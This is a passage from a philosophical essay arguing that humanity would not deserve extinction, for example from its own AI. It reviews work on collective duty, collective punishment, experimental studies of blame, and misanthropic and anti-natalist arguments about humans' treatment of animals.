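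Holly Lawford-Smith objects that an unorganised group lacks the powers it would have if organised, at least when its members have no practical way to organise. Her example, as Wringe reports it, is the German army under Hitler. The soldiers could have brought Hitler down if they had organised, but in practice they couldn't organise, so she does not blame the army for leaving him in power. Wringe thinks the army was to blame as an institution, and that its structure and ethos may explain why nobody acted. That is plausible for an army, but it doesn't help to show that humanity can be to blame, since humanity has neither a chain of command nor an ethos.

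Schwenkenbecher (2013), in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*, takes a position in between. In her example, five passers-by see a car crash, and saving the driver will take all of them: two to warn the traffic, one to phone for an ambulance, and two to pull him out and give first aid. None of them can have a duty to save him alone, because none of them can do it. Schwenkenbecher thinks they have the duty jointly, much as two people can dance a tango together without becoming a third person. She doesn't extend this to everyone on Earth, because people can have a joint duty only if they can form a common goal and have some idea of what the others will do, and she thinks humanity can't. She calls this an empirical point, so better communications or institutions might change it.

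In *Abilities and Obligations*, Stephanie Collins makes the most direct case against humanity's having duties, but she first concedes that humanity is probably able to tackle climate change. On her account, a group is able to bring about an outcome if each member is able to play a part in a pattern of behaviour that would reliably produce it. By this test, humanity could arrange for everyone who can touch their nose to do so at four o'clock next Tuesday. People won't do this only because they have no reason to, and they would if aliens threatened to destroy the planet otherwise. Fifty philosophers at a conference, by contrast, are not able to hit fifty bull's-eyes tonight, because somebody would almost certainly miss. Humanity is surely also able not to build a dangerous AI, which requires only that everyone refrain, so inability is a poor excuse for failing to prevent either threat.

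But she denies that humanity has a duty to stop it. Her argument has two premises:

1. A group that is not an agent cannot make decisions.
2. Only something that can make decisions can have an obligation.

It follows that a group that is not an agent has no obligations.

One test of the first premise is to suppose that every human decides to halt climate change. Collins says that this would be eight billion decisions, with no further decision made by humanity. Each person has the final say over only their own decision. Saying that "humanity decided" would explain nothing more than saying that "each human decided". And if only 90% of people had decided, there would be no fact about whether humanity had, because humanity has no rule about majorities. She says much the same about people who argue on an internet forum until they all agree.

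Mutual promises are a harder case for Collins. If I say that I'll go for a walk if you will, and you answer "Then I will", the philosopher David Velleman holds that we have settled the matter together. Collins compares this to a driver who decides to turn left if the car ahead does. Two people's decisions cause that turn, but nobody would call it a group decision. This is her least convincing reply, since two people who shake hands on a plan do seem to have decided something together, which the drivers haven't. But this weakness matters little in the case of humanity, because eight billion people have never exchanged promises.

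In support of the second premise, Collins points out that we make demands of adults, companies and states, but not of infants or volcanoes. The point of telling someone about a duty is to affect what they decide. She imagines God or aliens using a giant loudspeaker to order the world to halt climate change. Anyone who heard this would feel that the speaker had overestimated them.

The loudspeaker test seems to pick out the right groups, even though a citizen who heard the order "Halve your country's emissions" would feel as helpless as someone who heard the order to humanity. States certainly have duties, and they have ministers and officials whose job is to turn such an order into laws and budgets. Humanity has no officials to carry out an order addressed to it.

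A group can also be at fault for being unable to decide. If a chemical company abolished its safety committee and then had an explosion, it could not excuse itself by saying it had nobody to think about safety. If humanity's disorganisation were like this, Collins's argument would excuse groups that should be blamed. But humanity never had a decision-making body that it could have abolished. Particular governments have obstructed particular agreements, and because governments are agents, they can be blamed for that.

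### Blame without a broken duty

Collins deliberately leaves open whether humanity is to blame for climate change. Her conclusion rules out blaming humanity only if a group must have broken a duty of its own to be to blame. That principle is attractive because it seems unfair to blame anyone for something they had no duty to avoid. Niels de Haan rejects it for groups. In *On the Relation between Collective Responsibility and Collective Duties* (2021), he argues that when members break their own duties, a group that is not an agent can bear more blame than the sum of theirs, even if the group itself broke no duty.

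Suppose thousands of doctors occasionally prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic to get rid of an insistent patient, and a valuable drug stops working as a result. Each doctor is guilty of a minor lapse, and their combined blame still seems too small for the loss of a drug that would have saved many lives. Someone who agrees with de Haan could assign the rest of the blame to the doctors as a group. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*, one of the four kinds of group liability that the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished also rests on a fault that does not divide among the members.

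List warns against inferring too much from such a shortfall. Wishing that somebody were answerable for a whole disaster doesn't show that anybody is. It may just be an unfortunate fact about morality that small faults can cause large harms. The doctors' case also makes one wonder what the extra blame would do, since an unorganised group can't feel guilty, apologise or change its policy. If we ask the doctors to do these things instead, we are blaming the individual doctors again.

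The outcome of this dispute hardly matters for the desert argument, though. Suppose de Haan is right and humanity carries some blame for climate change, or for a fatal AI, beyond what any person carries. Extinction would still fall on every human being, and by definition that extra blame does not.

### Who would have to organise

The two sides are close on what people should do. Wringe thinks that when a group has a serious duty that it can't meet without organisation, each member must promote that organisation "to the extent that it is in their power". A duty is serious in his sense if failing to meet it would violate the basic rights of many people. Without this limit, a shared duty not to drop litter might commit everyone to founding a world state. Collins denies that humanity has any duty to pass on to its members, but she too says that the problem gives every agent an obligation. Schwenkenbecher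 thinks that individuals may have duties to help form a body that can act, and that those best placed to start joint action have the strictest duties.

What other people do limits these duties. On Schwenkenbecher's account, I must contribute until I have reason to believe that too few others will. I can't use this as an excuse without checking whether it's true, and if I could persuade the others with reasonable effort, I must try. Everyone could still end up saying "I will if you will" while nobody acts, and the laboratories in the AI race are close to this position.

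Schwenkenbecher borrows a solution from the political theorist Robert Goodin. For example, each of two laboratories, A and B, should promise to slow down if the other does, and also to slow down if the other has made that first promise. Because B has made the first promise, A's second promise requires A to slow down. B's first promise then requires B to slow down too. A laboratory that makes only the first promise has not done all that it should.

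So the duty to organise is very unequal. A president can call a summit, and the head of a large AI company can make Goodin's two promises in public. A scientist can explain the danger to people who will listen. The Malawian farmer who has never heard of OpenAI has no power to promote a treaty on AI and, by Wringe's own wording, no duty to do so.

The duty also does not require success. As Schwenkenbecher notes, once people have set up a body that can act, no single member controls what it decides. A diplomat might work on a climate treaty for twenty years and then see other governments wreck it. She is in the same position as the passenger who asked for help and was ignored. A species could therefore fail to organise, and go extinct as a result, even though many of its members had done everything morality required of them.

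### From a broken duty to a deserved penalty

Wringe and Schwenkenbecher write about what people should do from now on, and Schwenkenbecher expressly sets aside blame for the past. One can accept all their claims about duties and still think that humanity deserves nothing in particular. A person who breaks a duty may have a good excuse. If she doesn't, she is to blame, but most blame calls for an apology, an effort to put things right, or a few harsh words from a friend. Only some wrongs deserve punishment, and the punishment must be proportionate to the wrong.

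Held's bystanders show that deserving blame is different from deserving legal punishment or death. They broke about as clear a duty as strangers can have, and a man was strangled to death. Most of us would think very badly of them and expect them to be ashamed for the rest of their lives. Yet the law in England and most American states generally does not punish people for failing to rescue a stranger, and even people who want to change the law are unlikely to say that the five bystanders deserve to be strangled.

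Collins mentions that an agent excused from a duty may still owe regret, apology and compensation. An agent that fails without an excuse presumably owes at least as much. If the big emitters have failed in a duty to organise, they owe help to the people whose fields have dried out or whose houses have flooded. Extinction would prevent them from giving that help, and it would kill the people they owe it to. Extinction as a punishment would be like sentencing everyone in the subway car to death for the bystanders' failure, including the passenger who called for help and the man on the floor.

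## Punished nations and cities: whether innocent members share a group's guilt

Suppose these doubts about blaming humanity are mistaken, and humanity as a group is guilty of serious negligence. Step 3 of the desert argument is that a group's members deserve whatever the group deserves.

In the Book of Genesis, Abraham protests against this kind of reasoning. When God tells him that the people of Sodom have sinned gravely, Abraham doesn't dispute it, but asks whether God will kill the righteous with the wicked, and whether he would spare the city if fifty righteous people lived there. God says he would. Abraham then lowers the number to forty-five, forty, thirty, twenty and ten, and God agrees each time, but Sodom doesn't have even ten. Shurkin, in *On Collective Punishment*, notes that the text doesn't encourage readers to think less of Abraham for being wrong about the city, and that Judaism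 associates him with kindness.

Abraham asked God to spare everyone in Sodom, including the guilty, if ten righteous people lived there. God agreed, but there were not ten. Angels led Abraham's nephew Lot out of the city with his wife and two daughters before the fire fell, and the story doesn't mention Sodom's babies.

### Guilt inherited from Adam

Anyone who defends step 3 has to explain how people who did nothing can share in the guilt. Christian theologians have worked on this problem for centuries, because some versions of the doctrine of original sin hold that everyone is born guilty of Adam's disobedience. The New England minister Jonathan Edwards defended that view in 1758. According to Vinit Haksar's *Moral agents* (1998), an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Edwards thought people today are accountable for Adam's sins because they belong to the same collective,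 humanity, and share his fallen nature.

Edwards argued that God could hold people guilty of Adam's sin even though Adam was a different person from his descendants. In his view, God creates the world afresh at every moment, and a man of forty is the same person as the baby he used to be only because God has decided to treat them as one. God can therefore treat Adam and his descendants as one too, much as a hundred-year-old tree is one plant with the sprout it grew from.

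Without God's decision, this argument rests almost entirely on shared nature. Many people would have behaved like the leaders of the AI companies in their position. But Haksar gives the Kantian reply that people with the same character are still separate agents, each with their own consciousness. If my neighbor robs a bank, I don't share his guilt just because I am as greedy as he is. Haksar also describes what can happen when people ignore this. During the partition of India, Hindus attacked Muslims who had harmed nobody, on the grounds that they shared characteristics with Muslims who had persecuted Hindus elsewhere, and Muslims justified attacks on Hindus the same way.

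Haksar also doubts that a group can deserve to suffer at all. We can reasonably say that the International Monetary Fund ought to do more for poor countries. But even God could not send the IMF to hell, because the IMF has no experiences of its own. God could send its staff there, but they would have to deserve it themselves. Similarly, even if humanity as a group deserved to suffer, only individual people could suffer.

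### Feinberg's four kinds of group liability

In a 1968 essay, Joel Feinberg distinguished four ways in which a group can be liable for harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives examples of each:

- **The group is liable although most members are not at fault.** The U.S. Navy sometimes cancels shore leave for all the enlisted sailors on a ship because several of them have misbehaved.
- **Every member has the same fault, but only some of them cause harm.** Many people drive home drunk, and one of them hits somebody.
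- **Every member's fault contributes to the harm.** The people in a looting mob all take part, though the leaders do more than the stragglers.
- **The group is at fault, but the fault does not divide among its members.** A philosophy department promises to supervise a student's dissertation. The two professors who agreed to do it leave, and none of the others is willing to read it. The department has broken its promise, although none of the remaining professors made one.

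Humanity is more like the drunk drivers than the mob, because most people are careless about distant dangers but have contributed nothing to the AI race. Feinberg saw some point in ascribing a "common fault" to everyone, to show how widespread dangerous character flaws are. But a baby has no such flaw yet, and Feinberg says that only the driver who had the accident is guilty of the injury.

If humanity is guilty as a group, it is like the philosophy department. But most of the people who would bear the penalty are like the well-behaved sailors, who are penalized for something they didn't do. Feinberg did not think such people were guilty. Hannah Arendt, in a reply to Feinberg, stressed that a person can be liable for what others have done but cannot be guilty of it. A father may have to pay for a window his daughter broke, but nobody thinks he broke it. H. D. Lewis (1948) took a stricter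 view. He wrote that if he had to name one ethical principle as especially certain, it would be that nobody is responsible, in the properly ethical sense, for another person's conduct.

Punishing innocent members can still have a purpose. Sailors who know they will all lose their leave if one misbehaves have a reason to watch one another, although according to the encyclopedia the Navy's practice mostly fails and damages morale. Some clans in harsh environments accept such arrangements because nobody there could survive alone. But group punishment can't encourage oversight by people who have no way to monitor OpenAI, such as the farmer in Malawi.

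### Punishing members in their roles

People often punish states and companies, and the innocent members of these groups usually suffer for it. Pasternak (2011), in *The Distributive Effect of Collective Punishment*, gives the example of a proposed boycott of Israeli universities. The boycott raises the question of whether a university is the kind of thing anyone can condemn, and the separate question of whether it would be right to cut off the individual academics who work there.

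Koons (2026) defends punishing whole states in *The Justice of Punitive Wars*. Koons imagines a country called Freedonia whose voting rules lead it to execute some innocent foreigners, although each of its three judges would have voted against the execution. Koons thinks that only Freedonia itself can be responsible for the deaths, and that punishing it would be fair. Its citizens would suffer, but Koons says that this would not punish them, just as punishing a thief does not punish the thief's body parts.

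This comparison is weak because a thief's feet have no interests of their own, whereas Freedonia's citizens do. Koons prefers the view that punishing a state should take from its citizens only what they have *as* citizens. For example, the victors in a war could fine the state's treasury or dismantle its public infrastructure. Similarly, if a baseball team steals the other side's signals, the league can strip it of its championships, and each player loses only what he had as a member of the team. Lawford-Smith (2018) argues along similar lines in *What's wrong with collective punishment?* that it is acceptable to punish members along with their group if the punishment affects them as members and not as private individuals.

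Even ending a group need not do its members much harm. Koons suggests that after the First World War the Allies could have dissolved Germany and divided its public property among new states such as Bavaria and Hanover, without necessarily leaving any German worse off overall. Virginia Held has proposed something like a death penalty for the worst corporations, which she thinks have no right to continue existing. Their employees would have to look for new jobs.

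In *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States* (2021), Pasternak argues that most citizens of a democracy are not to blame for its wrongs but should still help to pay for putting them right. In Collins's review of the book, the people to blame should pay first if they can be identified, but Pasternak thinks this is almost never practical. In some cases the cost can be divided on other grounds, such as which citizens profited from the wrong. Otherwise it is split equally among "genuinely intentional citizens", who knowingly take part in the life of the state by obeying its laws and paying its taxes, and who would still do so if they could stop without unreasonable hardship. Pasternak thinks that people who join a shared enterprise accept some of its consequences, good or bad.

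Collins isn't convinced. She points out that people usually act together to gain control over what happens, so it is odd to say they have accepted the results of decisions they couldn't control. Pasternak also relies on surveys that ask people how attached they are to their country, but people can feel strongly attached to a country they would leave if they could. Pasternak also makes exceptions for many people whom their state has alienated, such as some national minorities, and for most citizens of non-democratic countries.

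Pasternak's argument would excuse nearly everyone from bearing the burden of humanity's mistakes. Nobody chose to join humanity or can leave it except by dying, and humanity is not a democracy. Even if we treated the whole world as one state, it would be the kind whose ordinary members, on her view, should not have to bear that burden.

### Three worries about punishing "delinquent" states

The political theorist Toni Erskine and others have discussed what can go wrong when people punish states they regard as "delinquent". One worry is guilt by association, where people treat every citizen as a wrongdoer. Collins mentions Britons abroad who are berated for colonialism. Another is misdirected harm, where the punishers can't reach the state and hit its people instead. In the 1990s, sanctions meant to weaken Saddam Hussein's government made ordinary Iraqis much poorer, while Saddam stayed in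 power. A third is overspill, where even a well-aimed penalty harms people who were not its target. If a court closes a polluting factory, the café across the road may go out of business.

Koons replies that people already accept a good deal of overspill, since imprisoning a man deprives his children of his income and nobody concludes that prisons are unjust. Koons also suggests that the punishers could use fines to compensate innocent citizens. A contributor to a debate with Erskine, published by the Carnegie Council, proposes institutional reform as a punishment that would not misdirect harm toward individuals. For example, if a ministry did wrong because nobody was checking its decisions, the reform would introduce those checks.

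These replies work fairly well for fines and reforms, but none of them could defend extinction. They all depend on members having a life apart from the group, and on someone outside the group being able to limit or repair the damage. If the Allies had dissolved Germany, a Bavarian could have gone to work the next morning in an independent Bavaria. Being human isn't a role like being a citizen, so killing a woman "in her capacity as a human being" can't spare her as an individual.

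The closest parallel to dissolving Germany would be humanity ending because people stopped having children. The species would end, but each person could live out a full life. Even then, people who wanted children would lose something that matters to them as private individuals. But people who say we would deserve to be wiped out by our own AI do not have this kind of ending in mind.

Extinction would also leave nobody to compensate the innocent, and they couldn't be taken somewhere safe, as Lot was. Koons says punishment can aim at retribution, deterrence or reform, but after extinction there would be nobody to deter or reform. That leaves retribution, which Koons values very highly. If it is good in itself, Koons writes, it may be worth risking many people's lives to achieve. This claim is about the risk of killing innocent people in a war fought to impose a just penalty on a guilty state.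 A defender of the desert argument who borrowed it would be applying it to a case where killing innocent people is part of the penalty.

### Whether anyone deserves death for negligence

Extinction would kill innocent people, and even the guilty may not deserve to die. They were guilty of negligence, or at worst of recklessness, and legal systems rarely put people to death for either.

Under the Model Penal Code, negligent killing ordinarily carries at most five years in prison, and reckless killing at most ten. Reckless killing counts as murder only if it shows "extreme indifference to the value of human life". In Germany, the maximum for negligent killing is five years, and a court may impose a fine instead. English judges can give a life sentence for manslaughter by gross negligence, but the sentencing guidelines range from one to 18 years. The United Nations committee that interprets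 the main treaty on civil and political rights accepts the death penalty only for crimes involving intentional killing.

American law goes further than that in some cases. In 1978 the sons of Gary Tison, an Arizona prisoner, brought guns to him and another murderer and helped them escape. The two escaped men later shot a family whose car they had stolen. The sons had not fired at anyone and may not have wanted anyone to die, but the Supreme Court held in 1987 that a state could execute people who played a major part in such a crime with reckless indifference to human life. Someone might apply this standard to the executive who went ahead despite a 5% chance of killing everyone, but not to the official who never read the briefing.

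Some ancient laws were harsher. The Code of Hammurabi, which a Babylonian king issued almost 3,800 years ago, is one of the oldest surviving sets of laws. It orders the death of a builder whose badly built house collapses and kills its owner. If the collapse kills the owner's son, it orders the death of the *builder's* son. Very few people today would defend either death for negligence or the punishment of innocent relatives.

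A better argument for the death penalty would appeal to the number of victims. In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in the Indian city of Bhopal killed thousands of people. In 2010 a court convicted seven former managers of causing death by negligence and sentenced each of them to two years in prison, the maximum for that offense. Survivors were understandably furious at the leniency. Some had long demanded that India hang Warren Anderson, the former chairman of the American parent company. If killing thousands of people through carelessness deserves more than two years in prison, killing eight billion presumably deserves a much harsher punishment, but even the protesters who wanted Anderson hanged did not want the same for ordinary employees such as the company's typists.

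Legal penalties are only indirect evidence of what people deserve, since lawmakers may choose mild ones out of mercy or for fear of executing the wrong person. But the laws do reflect a widespread belief that heavier penalties require more serious fault. The philosopher Erin Kelly uses a similar idea in *Reparative Justice* (2018), arguing that if the burdens of repairing a wrong are lighter than criminal punishment, a weaker kind of fault may be enough to justify them. By that standard, a small tax to help the victims of climate change requires very little fault, while extinction, the heaviest possible burden, would require very serious fault.

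### Why people accept collective punishment

Despite these objections, many people are willing to punish a group for what a few of its members did. In *Collective punishment depends on collective responsibility and political organization*, Pereira, Berent and colleagues (2015) studied what makes them more willing. In the first experiment, 39 Swiss students read about someone who had copied part of a group assignment from the internet. They rated how harshly the professor should punish the whole group, from 1 (not at all) to 7. The average rating was 2.8 if the other members had not known about the copying, and 4.3 if they had known and done nothing.

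The next four experiments also varied whether the group's members chose their leader and made decisions together, or one person took charge and decided for everybody. The table shows the average support for punishing the group when its other members seemed less or more responsible for the offense.

| Offense and number of participants | What made the others seem more responsible | Egalitarian group | Hierarchical group |
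|---|---|---|---|
| Plagiarism (95) | They knew about it | 2.5 → 5.0 | 2.7 → 3.9 |
| Plagiarism (97) | They were a close-knit football team, not a random group | 2.5 → 3.5 | 2.6 → 2.2 |
| Violence by hockey fans (107) | They had encouraged and helped the attackers | 4.0 → 5.8 | 5.1 → 5.2 |
| Vandalism at a summer camp (148) | They covered up for the vandals | 3.2 → 3.7 | 3.7 → 3.2 |

Participants were consistently harsher towards egalitarian groups when the members seemed more responsible. With hierarchical groups, greater apparent responsibility made participants clearly harsher only in the first plagiarism case, and it made them more lenient in the vandalism case. Pereira and colleagues suggest that people may have seen those campers as simply obeying their leader. In a sixth experiment, with 137 adults recruited online, people who valued democracy more were harsher towards a guilty egalitarian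 group, apparently because it had disappointed them.

These participants were mostly following a sensible principle, that people who knew about a wrong or helped with it are more to blame. By that principle, most of humanity should bear little blame. But the results for the football team are less reassuring, because being close-knit is not a fault. Pereira and colleagues open their article with Osama bin Laden's claim that Americans could not be innocent of their country's crimes because they had freely chosen their government. The fact that some people may find this kind of argument persuasive does not mean that the office workers in the World Trade Center deserved to die.

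A study of baseball fans suggests that people can support collective punishment without thinking that the person who suffers is responsible. When a pitcher deliberately hits a batter with the ball, the other team's pitcher often retaliates by hitting one of the first pitcher's teammates. For *Revenge without responsibility* (2012), Cushman, Durwin and Lively asked 145 people outside stadiums in Boston and New York about such a case, and 44% found the retaliation morally acceptable. Only 19% accepted it when the victim belonged to an uninvolved third team. In a second survey, of 78 people, 70% accepted hitting the guilty pitcher and 39% accepted hitting his teammate.

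Cushman and colleagues then asked 131 members of online baseball forums whether the teammate was morally responsible for the original injury. Of the 80 who approved of hitting him, only a quarter said he was.

The order of the questions mattered too. Fans' judgments of the teammate's responsibility were almost unrelated to their approval of the retaliation when they judged responsibility first (a coefficient of 0.05), but much more strongly related when they judged the retaliation first (0.46). It looks as though some fans approved of the retaliation and then found a reason to blame the teammate. People who picture humanity destroying itself may similarly decide afterwards that it must have deserved it, though nobody has tested this.

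A survey can't settle what anyone deserves, because the fans could all have been wrong. Cushman and colleagues also point out that they studied spectators, not players or people who live with blood feuds. But their findings weaken one argument for step 3. If people can approve of punishing a man they don't hold responsible, then a widespread feeling that a group's punishment is fitting is poor evidence that its members deserve it.

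One of the surveys asked people about retaliation against their own side. Outside the Boston Red Sox's stadium, 43% of those asked about a Red Sox batter accepted that the other team could hit him for what his teammate had done. This is about the closest these experiments come to people saying "we'd deserve it", though the penalty was only a badly bruised leg.

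## Harm to animals: from a bad moral record to a deserved extinction

Hardly any legal system puts people to death for carelessness. Anyone who defends step 4 of the desert argument, that extinction would be a fitting penalty for humanity, therefore has to identify a worse crime. Philosophers who condemn humanity as a whole usually point to its treatment of animals. This charge also applies to far more people than a charge based on the AI race, because most people eat meat, while tens of thousands build advanced AI.

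### What people do to animals and what they add to the world

May (2018), in *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?*, argues tentatively that human extinction might make the world better but would still be a tragedy. He cites three harms: climate change is wrecking ecosystems, a growing human population is crowding out other species, and factory farms breed millions upon millions of animals for lives of misery. May thinks no other species harms animals on anything like this scale, although wild animals also kill one another, often horribly.

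May weighs these harms against art, science and wonder at the world, which other animals contribute barely or not at all. He argues that the world would lose something good if the music stopped, since people make music because they think it is worth making. This is his reply to people who would say the loss wouldn't matter because nobody would be left to miss it.

To weigh art against animal suffering, May asks how many people it would be worth sacrificing to save Shakespeare's works, and answers that even one innocent person would be too many. If art is worth so little human life, he argues, it can't be worth the suffering that people inflict on animals, unless animals hardly matter. But most people would also refuse to kill one innocent person to save two others, although two deaths are worse than one. Refusing to kill for Shakespeare may therefore show only that killing for art is wrong,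 not that art is worth less than a life. In May's other example, rescuers who find a bomb in the Louvre would save several visitors rather than the paintings. This avoids the problem, since the rescuers kill nobody either way. But extinction would also end people's enjoyment of their own lives, which the essay doesn't weigh against animal suffering.

In *5 Vital, Moral Questions About Perpetuating the Human Race*, a summary of his 2024 book *Should We Go Extinct?*, May says that most people's lives contain more happiness than unhappiness, and that people can shape their lives in ways other animals can't. As for the harm to animals, he reports that Americans slaughter about 130 million pigs, 32 million cows and eight billion chickens a year. He calculates that a typical American eats nearly 22 pigs, 1,560 chickens and 65 cows in a lifetime, though his national total implies only about six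 cows.

The extinction May has in mind would come about through people not having children. He doesn't ask anyone now alive to die, because they would have a lot to lose, whereas people who are never born lose nothing. He compares humanity to a couple who somehow know that their child will become another Stalin. May thinks they should not have the child, even though they would love it.

He also thinks humanity could change. Governments could close factory farms while helping people who can only afford cheap meat, and better education and jobs for women would slow population growth and therefore deforestation. If people can't learn to live in a more morally sensitive way, he writes in a passage that Daily Philosophy quotes, "the world might be better off without us". This condition would be odd if extinction were a punishment, because a murderer still deserves punishment after he gives up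 murder. If reform would remove the case for extinction, that case must rest on future harm.

The word "tragedy" also suggests something other than punishment. May compares humanity to a tragic hero, who does something seriously wrong but keeps our sympathy. Oedipus kills his father, King Lear drives away the daughter who loves him, and each sets off his own downfall, as humanity may. Aristotle held that we pity tragic heroes because they don't deserve their misfortune, and few people leave *King Lear* thinking that the king deserved his. People who say "we'd deserve it" may nonetheless be thinking of stories like these. In the essay, May sets aside whether humans deserve to die out, because that "would involve different considerations". He still called it a separate question when he wrote about the "moral hanging" for Literary Hub in 2024.

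### Misanthropy without hatred

Dictionaries define misanthropy as hatred of humankind. Several recent philosophers use the word for a negative moral verdict on humankind, which a person can reach without hating anybody. David E. Cooper, who held the tennis club to blame, uses it this way in *Animals and Misanthropy* (2018). Kidd's *Varieties of Philosophical Misanthropy* (2021) adopts Cooper's account and quotes Jonathan Swift, who detested "that animal called man" but heartily loved "John, Peter, Thomas, and so forth".

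To condemn humanity as a whole, a misanthrope needs more than a list of human vices. A defender of humanity can accept the whole list and blame the vices on a few psychopaths, or on wars and other breakdowns of order. Kidd calls this a confinement strategy. To block it, the misanthrope has to show that the failings occur nearly everywhere and that people have built them into their ordinary ways of life. Factory farming is a good example because it depends on millions of respectable people buying its products.

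Cooper sorts humanity's failings into six clusters, as listed in Halwani's *Virtuous Misanthropes* (2024): hatred, loutishness, mindlessness, bad faith, vanity and greed. Mindlessness includes negligence, carelessness and intellectual laziness. On this account, destroying ourselves by accident would add to humanity's bad moral record.

Cooper directs his verdict at humankind and its institutions more than at individuals. Norlock (2021), in *Misanthropy and Misanthropes*, agrees that the verdict is not just a way of blaming particular people. She draws on the philosopher Claudia Card, for whom a practice is evil if it foreseeably does intolerable harm and has no moral excuse, even if nobody involved is malicious. A poultry company could fit this description even if its managers have no wish to hurt animals.

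Svoboda (2022), in *A Philosophical Defense of Misanthropy*, worries that this lets individuals off too lightly, since institutions do only what people make them do. He asks readers to imagine a space probe that finds an intelligent species wiping out the rest of the life on its planet. Its members understand what is happening and have the means to stop, but the powerful ones prefer short-term gains and most of the others don't much care. Svoboda thinks we would condemn that species and should therefore condemn our own. He adds that if its members were more like rodents, we might call the result tragic but we wouldn't blame them.

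### Whether bad deeds count for more than good ones

People also run hospitals and rescue strangers from the sea, so a fair judge might call humanity morally mixed. Svoboda answers that, other things being equal, something morally bad about a person or a species weighs much more heavily than something morally good. He calls this the Asymmetry Thesis.

Suppose a woman has committed one murder and saved five lives, and all six people had equally long and healthy lives ahead of them. Svoboda accepts that she has done much more good than harm, but he thinks the murder matters more to our judgment of her than the five rescues. Similarly, he says that if a vandal slashes a painting and damages 5% of it, the painting loses far more than 5% of its value.

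Svoboda has no theory of why the thesis is true. He relies on its agreement with common sense, but common sense seems to support a narrower thesis. Someone who once told a cruel lie and later pulled five people out of a river is not a bad person. Murder and child abuse may be different because they are so serious that no amount of good makes up for them. Svoboda could probably accept restricting the thesis to very serious wrongs, because humanity's record includes plenty of them.

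A more awkward problem for Svoboda is that the same woman in his example did both the killing and the rescuing. Nobody would call a village murderous if it had one murderer and five lifeboat volunteers. Svoboda would answer that a great many people were involved in humanity's atrocities, which is a separate premise of his argument. That premise is clearly true of meat-eating. Many people also took part in genocide, but many others were its victims.

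Some people think that ignorance of how farms treat animals excuses meat-eaters. Svoboda has taught students about factory farming, and reports that many were somewhat disgusted but almost all shrugged and went on buying the same food. He infers that ignorance is often not what keeps people from changing, and that many would rather not find out. Students are not a random sample of humanity, but he doubts they are unusual in this.

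Even if the thesis is right about people, it doesn't follow that the world would be better without them. In Svoboda's own example, the world is better off because the woman existed, since five people are alive because of her and one is dead. The thesis is about how to judge the woman herself, yet Svoboda later uses the same asymmetry to argue that humanity's disappearance would be an improvement.

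He has other arguments for that conclusion. Sentient animals vastly outnumber humans, so even if each counts for only a small fraction of a person, together they may count for more. Each species is also irreplaceable in some way, and people are destroying thousands of them. He suggests that losing a storehouse of many great works of art would be worse than losing the *Mona Lisa*, even if the *Mona Lisa* is the greatest work of all. The argument from numbers depends on how well wild animals' lives go. Most young fish and frogs die within days or weeks of hatching, and it isn't obvious that a world with more of them would be happier.

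### Four ways of living with the verdict

A person who accepts the misanthropic verdict still has to decide what to do about it. Kidd describes four stances, the first two taken from Immanuel Kant.

The Enemy of Mankind wants to hurt people, or at least looks forward to their destruction. Kidd quotes a Reddit user who asked, "Where is a giant meteor when you need one?" The Fugitive tries to get away from people, perhaps to a monastery or a remote island. The Activist tries to reform humanity on a large scale. Kidd's example is Confucius, who spent most of his career trying to restore the morals of a violent age. A gatekeeper described him as a man who knew his task was impossible and persisted anyway. The Quietist expects no such improvement and lives modestly, doing some good nearby. The Daoist philosopher Zhuangzi took this approach, as does Cooper.

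The Enemy, the Fugitive, the Activist and the Quietist all accept the same verdict on humanity, but only the Enemy takes it as a reason to want humans dead. If they learned about a factory farm, the Enemy might burn it down, the Fugitive might grow vegetables somewhere far away, the Activist would campaign for a law against cages, and the Quietist might stop eating chicken and look after a few rescued hens.

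Kidd adds, in a review of May's book for Daily Philosophy, that people who call for extinction could also count as extreme Activists, because they too want to change human life on a large scale. Cooper rejects both engineered extinction and a worldwide refusal to have children, which he considers nihilistic and unrealistic.

### Benatar's case for having no children

David Benatar's better-known argument against having children concerns the harm that a child will suffer. He has a second argument, which concerns the harm that the child will do. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Natalism* sets it out, it has two premises:

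1. We have a presumptive duty not to create new members of any species that hurts and kills on a vast scale and will probably go on doing so.
2. Humans hurt and kill on a vast scale.

Benatar argues that we have a presumptive duty not to create new humans because humans are so destructive. As evidence of that destructiveness he cites genocides and pollution, but his largest numbers are for animals. People slaughter over 63 billion land animals and kill more than 100 billion aquatic ones each year. An average meat-eater consumes at least 1,690 animals in a lifetime, which the encyclopedia calls a rather low estimate. To support the premise that we have a presumptive duty not to create such destructive beings, he asks what we would think of someone who bred a new kind of animal as destructive as humans.

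A presumptive duty gives way if there is a good enough reason against it. Benatar (2015), in *The Misanthropic Argument for Anti-natalism*, thinks this happens very rarely, if ever. One such reason would be that a child will do more good than harm, but prospective parents can't know this in advance, and the good would have to make up for harm to animals as well as to people. Like Svoboda, Benatar gives bad deeds extra weight, and doubts that saving two lives makes up for one murder. He also refuses to count benefits to future generations, because those generations wouldn't exist if everyone did their duty. That seems too quick, since other people will go on having children whatever one couple decides, and the couple's daughter might one day find a cure for those children's diseases.

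The philosopher Andrea Sauchelli, who argues that refraining from having children is a collective duty, notes that Benatar's argument doesn't use the literature on collective responsibility. It has little need to, because the duty in Benatar's argument falls on each would-be parent separately. He doesn't have to show that humanity is an agent or that it is to blame for anything.

Benatar's argument doesn't require anyone to deserve anything either. Suppose a company plans to breed Svoboda's planet-wrecking rodents. It has a duty not to, even before the first rodent is born, although no rodent will ever deserve punishment. Now suppose all humans reform tomorrow and do almost no harm from then on. Benatar's first premise would no longer apply to them, because it covers only species that will probably go on causing harm, but a person who wanted humanity punished for its past would still want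 that.

Similarly, a doctor may quarantine a traveler who has caught a dangerous infection through no fault of her own, but must release her once she has recovered. Benatar claims only that would-be parents should refrain from having children. This premise doesn't go as far as even confining them, and it gives nobody a duty to stop them or to kill anyone.

### From "morally bad" to "deserves extinction"

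The misanthropic verdict supports a deserved extinction only with a further premise, such as that anything morally bad enough deserves to stop existing. Some people seem to believe this. In the forum post that listed retributivism among its arguments for extinction, the argument goes directly from humanity's terrible deeds to its punishment. May comes close at one point in his book, where he suggests, according to Kidd's review, that human extinction could be "a proper retribution". Kidd remarks that he would like to hear more about this.

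Hardly anyone accepts the premise when it is about a single person. A man who has bullied and cheated people for fifty years is a bad man, and he probably deserves to lose his friends. Supporters of the death penalty want to execute people for particular crimes, after a trial, and would not want to execute him for the way he has treated people.

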